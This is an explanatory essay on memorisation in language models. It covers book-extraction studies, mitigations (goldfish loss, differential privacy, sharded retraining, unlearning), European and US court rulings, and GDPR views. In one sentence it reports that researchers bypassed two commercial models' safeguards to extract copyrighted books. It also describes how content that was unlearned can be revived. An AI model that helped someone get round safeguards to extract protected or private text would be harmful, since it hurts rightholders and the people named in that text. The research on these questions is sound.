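By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorised almost nothing of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although all four books were in its training data.

The thresholds are tiny, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, but a probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens means the model gave the right token a probability of about 38 per cent on average (geometric mean). No passage of the control books' own prose did better. One control book can't guarantee a false-positive rate, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But when the researchers raised each threshold 100,000-fold, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* still qualified.

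Most of that text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word, or 18.7 per cent if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling an item "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with controls and would appear within a realistic number of attempts.

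Those tests require access to the model's probabilities, which companies rarely give to customers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 using only their written answers. They tried thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright. For each one they supplied a short opening and asked the model to continue, although they first had to bypass the safeguards of two models. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is

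recall = words in matching blocks ÷ words in the book

A block counts only if it has at least 100 matching words in the right order, with small gaps allowed. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
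| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Most other runs recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also output more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4.1 output no qualifying block of *A Game of Thrones*, but wrote scenes with the same characters and events in different words. None of the models got past the first stage for the romance novel *The Duchess War*. They also failed on a novel from July 2025, which was too recent for their training data.

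These figures can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1's 4.0 per cent also partly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter, and a more intensive procedure recovered more. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily, so an ordinary book would probably score much lower. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the commercial models of late 2026.

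### Why some items stay and others fade

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation. According to *Merlin* (2026), Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from one copy to ten adds about as much as going from ten to a hundred. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 8 billion weights that had been trained on the test passages 128 times could continue most of them almost perfectly for 500 tokens. *Merlin* also cites an estimate that a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

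Larger models memorise more. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) reports that the memorised share of a test set roughly tripled between the smallest and largest models of the Pythia family, which have 70 million and 12 billion weights. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained to study memorisation, with test items inserted a known number of times. The larger of the two model sizes needed fewer copies of an item before memorisation became measurable. With the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker after training on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. It was also weaker for items that appeared only early in training.

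Rarity matters because a model can learn to predict ordinary sentences from thousands of other texts. If letter C contains a telephone number, no other text helps, so the model can lower its loss on those digits only by encoding them. The evidence that rarity increases memorisation is less direct than the evidence for repetition. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on multilingual models that found more memorisation in languages with less training text than in similar, better-represented ones. Very regular text can also appear memorised when the model has learned only its template, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues found was often the case when Apertus seemed to recall tables and recipe lists well.

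The kind of model may also affect how much personal information leaks. Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with blanks and can fill in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. These leaked much less personal information than ordinary language models in the same test.

A single copy of letter C in a training set of trillions of tokens would therefore probably not come back word for word, though this would be more likely if the niece's cousins had all reposted it. The history society could create a greater risk by further training a small model on its own archive repeatedly. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) further trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles. After 100 passes, the model had memorised 84 of them word for word.

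Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorisation. *Merlin* reports that verbatim memorisation fell about tenfold when Katherine Lee and colleagues removed exact repeated passages in 2022. But a filter for exact repeats would miss a lightly edited copy of C, which contributes nearly as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

### Leaving words out of the loss

The *goldfish loss*, which Hans and colleagues introduced, keeps the item in the training data but leaves some of its tokens out of the calculation that updates the weights. Ordinary training averages the loss over every token. The goldfish loss averages it only over tokens with a mask value G of 1:

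loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here |G| is the number of tokens that count toward the loss. In the main version, about one token in four has a mask value of 0. The model still reads that token when predicting later ones, but the update doesn't train it to predict the token itself. When it later tries to reproduce the passage, it has to guess that token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

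The effect grows with the length of the passage. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each memorised token right, and so reproduces 256 tokens perfectly 77 per cent of the time. If the model instead has to guess every third token, with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the figure falls to 1 per cent. Over 16 tokens, the same change lowers the chance of a perfect copy only from 98 to 75 per cent. The method therefore protects a page of letter C much better than a short remark about the sister's illness.

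The software must leave out the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model will learn the missing ones from another copy. A fixed formula called a hash therefore determines whether each token is left out, based on the tokens just before it. Hans and colleagues' version uses the previous 13 tokens, and Apertus uses 50. If the niece adds the word "morning", the hash changes for the next 50 tokens and the software leaves out different ones there. Hernández-Cano and colleagues identify this as the method's main weakness. It is why Apertus could still reproduce passages from the Bible and Shakespeare.

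Otherwise the results are good. In the experiment with 100 Wikipedia articles, the goldfish model memorised none. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, leaving out 2 per cent of tokens kept an overlap score (where 1 is a perfect match) below 0.4 after 128 exposures, while most passages scored above 0.95 under ordinary training. Scores on general tests hardly changed in either study, though Hans and colleagues found that a model may need more training to make up for the tokens left out.

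They also trained models on Wikipedia articles mixed into a larger dataset. Training on the articles improved the goldfish models' scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, as much as the ordinary model's. The method can therefore suppress an article's wording while the model still learns from its content. That might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but it might not satisfy the teacher. Statistical tests of whether an item was in the training data still worked, with slightly lower accuracy.

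### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is stricter, because it limits the influence of each item on the whole model, including what the model learns about facts. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. Let X and X′ be two datasets that differ by one protected unit, such as one letter, and let S be any set of possible results. A training method M is differentially private if

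P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with X and X′ swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less difference the letter can make, while δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The limit also covers anything people later do with the model. Suppose a model trained without letter C would mention the sister's illness once in a million answers, as a lucky guess. With ε at 2, training on C could raise that to at most about 7.4 in a million, since e² is 7.4, plus δ.

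To do this, developers calculate the slopes for each unit separately, whereas ordinary training averages them over a batch. They shrink any set of slopes that exceeds a fixed size, which limits how much one unit can change the weights, and then add random noise before updating the weights.

In *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-weight model with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They ran the standard 50-token test on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. They did detect some in every earlier Gemma model they compared, all of which were trained without differential privacy.

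The guarantee depends on what counts as one unit, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents or only part of a long one. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the blog post *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially doesn't retain a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that protecting each person's data as a single unit would be better where developers can tell whose data is whose.

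Copies of a letter in different sequences count as separate units, and the guarantee weakens with each one. For *k* copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). Three copies raise it from 7.4 to about 400, and seven copies, the most that VaultGemma's sampling could produce from one document, raise it to 1.2 million. Multiplying a one-in-a-million probability by 1.2 million gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out. These are worst cases, and the tests found nothing so bad. But for the guarantee to cover letter C as the teacher understands it, the developers would have to find the niece's copy and treat all copies of C as one unit.

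The cost in ability is large. This table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |

Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training. Still, VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, and they expect better methods to narrow the gap.

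Models trained with differential privacy also make more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained an older model, GPT-J 6B, on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8 per cent with ε at 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε at 8. The drop at 16 could be due to chance, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in that model's articles. VaultGemma also did worse than the ordinary Gemma models.

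Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones. The model learned a fact only after it recurred several times, and tended to write something false when it hadn't learned the truth. A private model might therefore wrongly write that the flood reached the mill on Thursday. Such an answer protects letter D's contents but is of little use to a local historian.

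### What permission to train can include

The teacher allowed every use of letter D, so a model that recites it stays within her permission. But another person might want models to learn from a letter without anyone being able to read it. In the IETF vocabulary, that would be `search=n, ai-use=n, train-ai=y`. A company could follow all three settings and still produce a model that outputs the letter to strangers.

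For such a letter, permission to train has become permission to store and reproduce. If a few thousand attempts produce a passage, the weights clearly count as storage under the teacher's form, because someone could rebuild the text from them, whether or not courts consider them a copy. The case for calling them storage is much weaker if the model's probability of producing the passage is 10⁻²¹, because nobody could find it without already having the letter. It therefore seems sensible to count a passage as stored if a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

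Nobody can say before training which letters a model will memorise. *The Da Vinci Code* and *Killer Instinct* are both thrillers that were in Llama's training data, and the model memorised most of one and almost none of the other. A developer can count copies of a letter and estimate the odds, but it has to train the model to find out. It can then test every letter, though one prompt may extract a letter that another did not.

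These tests also detect only matching wording. If the teacher's concern is that a model might reveal her sister's illness, a paraphrase does the same harm as a quotation, but the 50-token test would miss the paraphrase.

A consent form for training should therefore say that the model may retain parts of the letter and repeat them, and that the developer can reduce this risk but not predict it for a particular letter. Someone who would agree to training only if nobody could ever read the letter should refuse, unless the developer offers differential privacy with a small ε and a privacy unit that covers every copy of the letter. At present, this would make the model much weaker, and few companies are likely to accept that for one letter.

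## Whether the law treats a trained model as a stored copy

Judges have begun to decide whether text memorised in a model's weights is legally a copy. Suppose the teacher deposits a fifth letter, E, and agrees to training on it but refuses storage. A company could train a model on E and then erase the file. But if the model has memorised E and the law treats that as a copy, the company is still storing the letter. Nobody can predict which letters a model will memorise, so the only safe way to respect a refusal of storage would be to keep the letter out of training.

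The answer also affects which country's law applies. Copyright is national, so a developer who trains a model in a permissive country may escape liability elsewhere for the training itself. But if the weights contain copies, so does every server that stores the model, and courts in the server's country can act.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. ChatGPT produced altered versions of the lyrics without searching the web.

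OpenAI called nearly all of these answers hallucinations. It accepted that training on the lyrics had helped shape the weights, but argued that a copy requires an identifiable set of data that embodies the work. With every earlier technology, someone could point to such data, even if in fragments. In a language model, OpenAI said, no group of weights represents a particular text, and the probability of a sequence of words emerges only when the model processes a prompt.

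The Munich court rejected this on 11 November 2025. According to the headnotes of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output from a simple prompt. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that the judges found the matches too long and complex to be a coincidence. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court also considered the probabilities of the memorised tokens, which were often close to 100 per cent.

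German law treats a work as reproduced if it is fixed in a physical form that lets people perceive it, even indirectly. The court found that the weights on OpenAI's servers met this definition, and that GEMA didn't have to identify which weights held which song. The exception for text and data mining covers copies made to assemble a training set, but the court held that it doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the model.

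OpenAI also argued that rightholders who put lyrics online consented to the usual uses, and that these uses had included training language models since 2018. But the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models without GEMA's consent, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

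### Six melodies and 176 attempts

On 31 July 2026, the same chamber extended this reasoning to music, ruling against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno argued that the finished model couldn't contain the training recordings because its software had rounded them to a limited set of values. It added that the model's weights were too small to hold even 1 per cent of the training data. But GEMA claimed only that the weights held these six works, and songs that appear often in the training data are the most likely to remain in the weights.

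According to Conventus Law, the court inferred that the melodies were in the weights. GEMA's prompts contained lyrics, a style and a title, but no tune. Lyrics constrain the rhythm a little, but they fit many melodies, so the judges concluded that the original melody could only have come from the model. They didn't require an exact copy. They compared the weights to an MP3, which leaves out details people can't hear, and to a type of JPEG in which the information is scattered through the file.

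GEMA had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. One match in 176 attempts is a rate of roughly 0.6 per cent, which is above the 0.1 per cent that Cooper and colleagues use as their threshold for extractable text. The court reasoned that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the weights and probabilities stay the same. That is correct, though more attempts also make a chance match more likely. A close match to a whole melody is unlikely to be luck, but pop songs resemble one another. Giving the model the same number of attempts at songs released after its training would strengthen the inference that it had memorised the originals.

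In the most far-reaching part of the judgment, the court said that the mining exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all if current technology can't prevent memorisation. Neither side in the OpenAI case disputed that researchers had found no complete way to stop models from outputting training text. Together, these points would make most commercial training on protected works in Germany unlawful without a licence. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the earlier judgment more narrowly, as permitting training that doesn't lead to memorisation. Even that rule would be awkward for developers, who would learn only after training a model whether they had needed permission. The Suno ruling can still be appealed.

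### Getty's photographs in London

A week before the first Munich judgment, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

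Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing the trained model into the UK. English law prohibits importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model qualified because making its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)" isn't an infringing copy (Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

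The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that particular models had output particular lyrics. Getty's argument didn't depend on any photograph being in the weights, and the judge found that none was. If Getty had proved that a photograph was in the weights, the ruling that an article can be intangible would have helped its case. Such evidence may be obtainable, since in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about 100 training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

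Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and argues that an article can be one in law without containing an actual copy. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a model could count as an infringing copy in England even if it hasn't memorised anything.

### Can something unreadable be a copy?

The best argument against treating weights as copies starts from the fact that anyone who opens the file sees billions of numbers, no part of which is letter E. IPKat's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes that a copy exists only when people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Without a limit like this, almost any statistical trace of a work might count as a copy. IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* compares a model to someone who reads a text in one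 country and recites it in another. The recital may infringe copyright, but no one would call the person a copy of the text.

The reply is that many copies, such as compressed or encrypted files, are unreadable without the right software. The important question is where the words come from when they appear. If someone types in only a song's title and gets three correct verses back without a web search, the verses must have come from the weights. The comparison with a traveller also fails because a company can duplicate its model exactly and install it on a thousand servers, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

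This reply seems right for text that comes out easily. It would even satisfy the IPKat test in the GEMA case, since asking a chatbot for lyrics is a normal use. It works much less well for a passage so improbable that only someone who already had the original could find it. So it makes more sense to ask whether a model contains a copy of a particular letter than whether models contain copies in general. The teacher would have to test for letter E, and a result for one model wouldn't show whether the next one contains it.

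### The EU's highest court may not answer

A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice would bind the German courts, and the Court's first case on generative AI is nearly ready for judgment. The Hungarian web publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both training on press articles and the chatbot's answers.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice doesn't bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that it decline to answer the training questions. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he did so because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and because training isn't an "online use" of them, which is what the press publishers' right covers. Szpunar still discusses training in *Opinion of Advocate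 General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of these views are provisional. He treats training as involving acts of reproduction, but concludes that the mining exception generally permits them. That is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's broader statement in the Suno case, and the conflict will remain if the judges follow his advice.

Szpunar's advice on the chatbot's answers is relevant to summarisation. The press publishers' right protects an article's expression, not its facts. A chatbot's answer may infringe that right if the wording is still recognisable and readers no longer need the original. It also matters whether the chatbot bypassed a paywall or another effective barrier to reach the article. On this view, an assistant that only reported when the flood reached the mill would not infringe the right. The teacher's rule for letter B is stricter than the protection newspapers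 get, because it forbids even a paraphrase of the facts.

### Two rulings in California

In the United States, a court can find that a company made a copy and still excuse it as *fair use*. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the company took and the effect on the market for the original. If the use is fair, the company needs no permission, so the copyright owner's refusal has no force under copyright law.

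In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled separately on training and on keeping the books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and had also bought printed ones, scanned them and thrown the paper away. The judge found that training Claude on the authors' books and scanning the purchased books to replace the paper copies were both fair use, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent general-purpose library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case and to destroy the pirated files.

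The authors argued that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books. Judge Alsup assumed for the ruling that this was true, and still found the training fair. It mattered that the authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave infringing copies to users. He said they would have had "a different case" if it had done so.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the thirteen authors who sued hadn't produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many other circumstances. Tests designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the books had yielded no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any one book. By Cooper and colleagues' broader measure, however, Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorised *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the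 thirteen.

Neither judge had to decide whether weights are copies. The US Copyright Office suggested in a May 2025 report that they can be if the model has retained substantial protected expression. The Munich court left the question open when it applied US law to Suno's training in America. It rejected fair use and distinguished the two Californian cases because Suno's training material had reappeared in the outputs.

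*Bartz* comes closest to the teacher's separate permissions. But she might not expect that, under this ruling, an American company could be liable for keeping an unlawfully obtained file of letter E and not for the model it trained on that file, even if the model had memorised the letter.

### Personal data in the weights

Letter C mentions the illness of the teacher's sister. Copyright wouldn't help her, because she didn't write the letter and copyright doesn't protect facts. But if she is alive and the GDPR applies, information about her illness is personal data, whatever words a model uses to reveal it. That raises the similar question of whether the weights contain personal data.

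Hamburg's data protection authority said in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a trained language model does not store personal data. It argued that training breaks text into tokens, which are fragments too small to carry information about a person, and that the weights record only relations between them. Storing a language model would therefore not count as processing personal data. People could still exercise their rights over the training data and a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

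The argument from fragments would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, since no single letter in it carries information about the sister. Yet the file reveals her illness through the way its letters are arranged. The Hamburg paper argues more convincingly that extracting personal data can take more effort than anyone is reasonably likely to spend, which EU law takes into account.

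The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, made likelihood the test in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
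- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

The Board gave no numerical threshold. It told authorities to examine how the developer chose and filtered the training data, how well the model resists known attacks, and what records the developer kept. If the records don't show that the model is anonymous, an authority may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The sister is therefore in a better position than GEMA, which had to get the lyrics out of ChatGPT to prove its case.

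The Board's test seems better because it depends on what people can learn from a model, not on how the model holds it. On the Hamburg view, the sister could ask the company to block answers about her illness but couldn't demand any change to the weights. Under the Board's test, her right to erasure may extend to the weights if the model isn't anonymous.

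## Removing an item after training

Suppose a company trained a model on letter D with the teacher's permission, and a year later she withdraws that permission. The company can erase the file within minutes, but the letter's effect on the model's weights remains. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen items, called the *forget set*, had never been in its training data. Here the forget set contains only letter D.

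### What the unlearned model should match

The natural comparison is with a model retrained from the start without D. But because training is partly random, two runs on the same data end with different weights. Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained model, number by number, would therefore prove little. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare the chances of each outcome instead. Let A be the training method, X the full dataset, F the forget set and U the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if, for any set S of possible models,

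P(U(A(X), F) ∈ S) = P(A(X without F) ∈ S)

In other words, training on D and then unlearning it must be exactly as likely to produce any given model as never training on D at all. A weaker version allows a small difference, measured with the same ε and δ as differential privacy:

P(U(A(X), F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(X without F) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning again.

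A model trained with differential privacy already satisfies the weaker version for any one protected unit, because the training limited how much that unit could change the model. Its developer could therefore respond to the teacher's withdrawal by doing nothing. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people think this is good enough. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree, because the item can still have a small effect and someone who withdraws it is asking for none. A small ε should reassure the teacher if she only fears that the model will repeat her letter, but not if she objects to the letter being used at all.

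Both definitions describe a method, and nobody can confirm either by prompting one finished model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that matching a retrained model's answers on a limited set of prompts doesn't establish exact unlearning. Inspecting the weights doesn't establish it either, because training with or without D could in principle produce the same weights.

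### Retraining part of the system

Retraining from scratch meets the exact definition, but few companies would do it for one letter. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which the developer has to set up before training:

1. Split the data at random into shards, say 20, with each item in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing anything between the models.
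3. To answer a question, run all 20 models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove D, delete it from its shard and retrain only that shard's model.

The other 19 models never trained on D, so the result is the same as if the whole system had been retrained without it.

One deletion means retraining one shard in 20, or 5 per cent of the system. If the company collects K requests for randomly placed items and handles them together, the share of the S shards it should expect to retrain is

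1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards and 50 requests, the expected share of shards affected is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. That is 18 or 19 of the 20 shards, so the company saves very little.

| Requests handled together | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 60 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard, which would be 60 here. Handling the 50 requests one at a time would take even more training, since 50 × 5 per cent is two and a half full training runs. The company therefore has a reason to let requests pile up while the teacher waits.

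The "sliced" part of SISA reduces the work a little further. The developer feeds each shard's data to its model in slices and saves the weights before adding each one. To remove D, the developer can resume training from the weights saved just before D's slice. With R slices, this takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the work of retraining the shard. With 50 slices per shard, one deletion takes about 3.4 per cent of the work of retraining the whole system instead of 5 per cent, but the developer has to store 1,000 sets of weights.

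The greater drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only one shard of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on image and shopping data, using 20 shards with 50 slices each. On two simple tasks, it was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which requires recognising 1,000 kinds of object, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletion requests and lost 19.45 percentage points. Starting each model from one already trained on public data greatly reduced such losses, but the deletion guarantee then doesn't cover anything in the public data.

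A language model split this way would probably lose more, because writing fluent text is harder than recognising objects. Bogen and colleagues add that nobody can apply such a method to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Designs that keep items in an external database or a removable module avoid some of these drawbacks.

SISA also removes only the items on the list. If the niece had posted a copy of D, it would probably be in another shard, and that shard's model would still be affected by it. The guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete without regard to the published models, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. In practice, someone is most likely to withdraw a letter after seeing a model reproduce it. The paper's remedy is to draw each shard independently, so that one item can be in several.

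### Changing the finished model

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished weights and train them further. They usually minimise an objective of the form

forget term + λ × retain term

The forget term shrinks as the model stops reproducing the forget set. The retain term penalises damage to everything else, and λ sets their relative weight. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

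*Gradient ascent* takes the ordinary training step and reverses its sign:

new weight = old weight + (learning rate × slope)

Each step now raises the loss on D. Suppose the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 90 per cent after "The flood reached the mill on" (a loss of 0.11). Gradient ascent might push the probability down to 1 per cent (a loss of 4.6) and then to 0.01 per cent (9.2). The loss has no upper limit, so unless someone stops the process, the weights keep changing until the model produces nonsense on every subject.

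Reversing the sign doesn't undo the original training, because the slopes at the finished weights differ from those when the model trained on D, and many later steps built on the step that used D. The method also has the wrong target. A model that had never trained on D might give each day of the week about 14 per cent, so 0.01 per cent for "Tuesday" is too low.

*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, treats the forget set as examples of what the model should not write. If p is the probability the model now gives an item and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, then

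forget term = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a small constant, such as 0.1. This term approaches zero as p falls, so there is less and less to gain from pushing further. Mathematically, each update is a gradient ascent update multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This factor starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.02 once each token in a 50-token passage has 40 per cent of its former probability, so NPO slows down where gradient ascent would keep going. Like gradient ascent, NPO can change weights anywhere in the model, and its objective depends only on the model's output probabilities.

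*Representation misdirection*, or RMU, works in the middle of the calculation. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns every token into a new list of numbers. Let h be the list at one chosen layer, h₀ the list the original model produced there, and r a fixed list of random numbers. Then

forget term = average of |h − r|² over the forget set

retain term = average of |h − h₀|² over other text

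Developers usually change the weights in only a few layers, up to the chosen one. When the model then processes text like D, the later layers receive something close to noise and can make little use of it, but their input for other text is roughly the same as before. The later layers haven't changed, so anything in them that helped to produce "Tuesday" is still there.

None of these three methods comes with a proof that the resulting model is close to a retrained one in the sense of ε and δ, so researchers have to test them.

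### How TOFU and MUSE score forgetting

TOFU, one of the most widely used tests, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because nobody had written about these authors before, researchers control exactly what a model has learned about them. They train a model on all 200, make it unlearn some, say ten, and compare it with one trained only on the other 190.

For each question about the ten authors, the researchers calculate the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to several wrong answers and the probability it assigns to the right one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios differ between the unlearned model and the retrained one. The main score, called forget quality, is the p-value of that test, so a high score means the test found no clear difference. A separate score covers the remaining authors and general knowledge.

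MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Among other things, it measures whether the model can still continue a passage word for word or answer questions about the content, whether a statistical test can detect that the text was in the training data, and how well the model still handles other text.

A high forget quality means only that the test found no difference. This doesn't establish removal, especially when ten authors supply just 200 questions. Many scores also depend on the model's most probable answer, so they miss answers it would give one time in a hundred.

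Tests of unlearning usually ask direct questions, but a model that fails to name Tom Cruise's nationality might still name the continent his country is on. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods with direct questions and six kinds of indirect ones, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. After unlearning with NPO, one of the six methods, Llama 3.1 8B lost 71.9 per cent of its correct answers to direct questions. It lost only 26.8 per cent on questions that require inferring that a premise is false because its consequence is false.

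Unlearning doesn't always lower scores more on direct questions than on indirect ones. With RMU, the same model lost 22.0 per cent on direct questions and more than that on four of the six indirect kinds. A large drop on indirect questions isn't good evidence of forgetting, because a model that reasons worse after unlearning will also fail indirect questions about facts it still retains. A small drop is fairly good evidence that the model still retains the fact.

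### How removed content comes back

If D were really gone, the model should be no more likely to recover it than a model retrained without it. Researchers have tried several ways to bring back unlearned content, and even ordinary further training can do it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to revive the authors' full names by training it on two sets of harmless questions.

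One set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and the other contained questions about the full names of different authors. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored no names, even though its questions contained them. Training on the second set restored names after a few updates. After unlearning with another method, SCRUB, training on the second set restored the names completely.

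So similar sentence structure seems to matter more than a shared subject in bringing back unlearned material. A company that unlearns D could therefore restore it by later training the model on thousands of unrelated letters written in much the same way. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget set in varied ways before unlearning reduced this problem.

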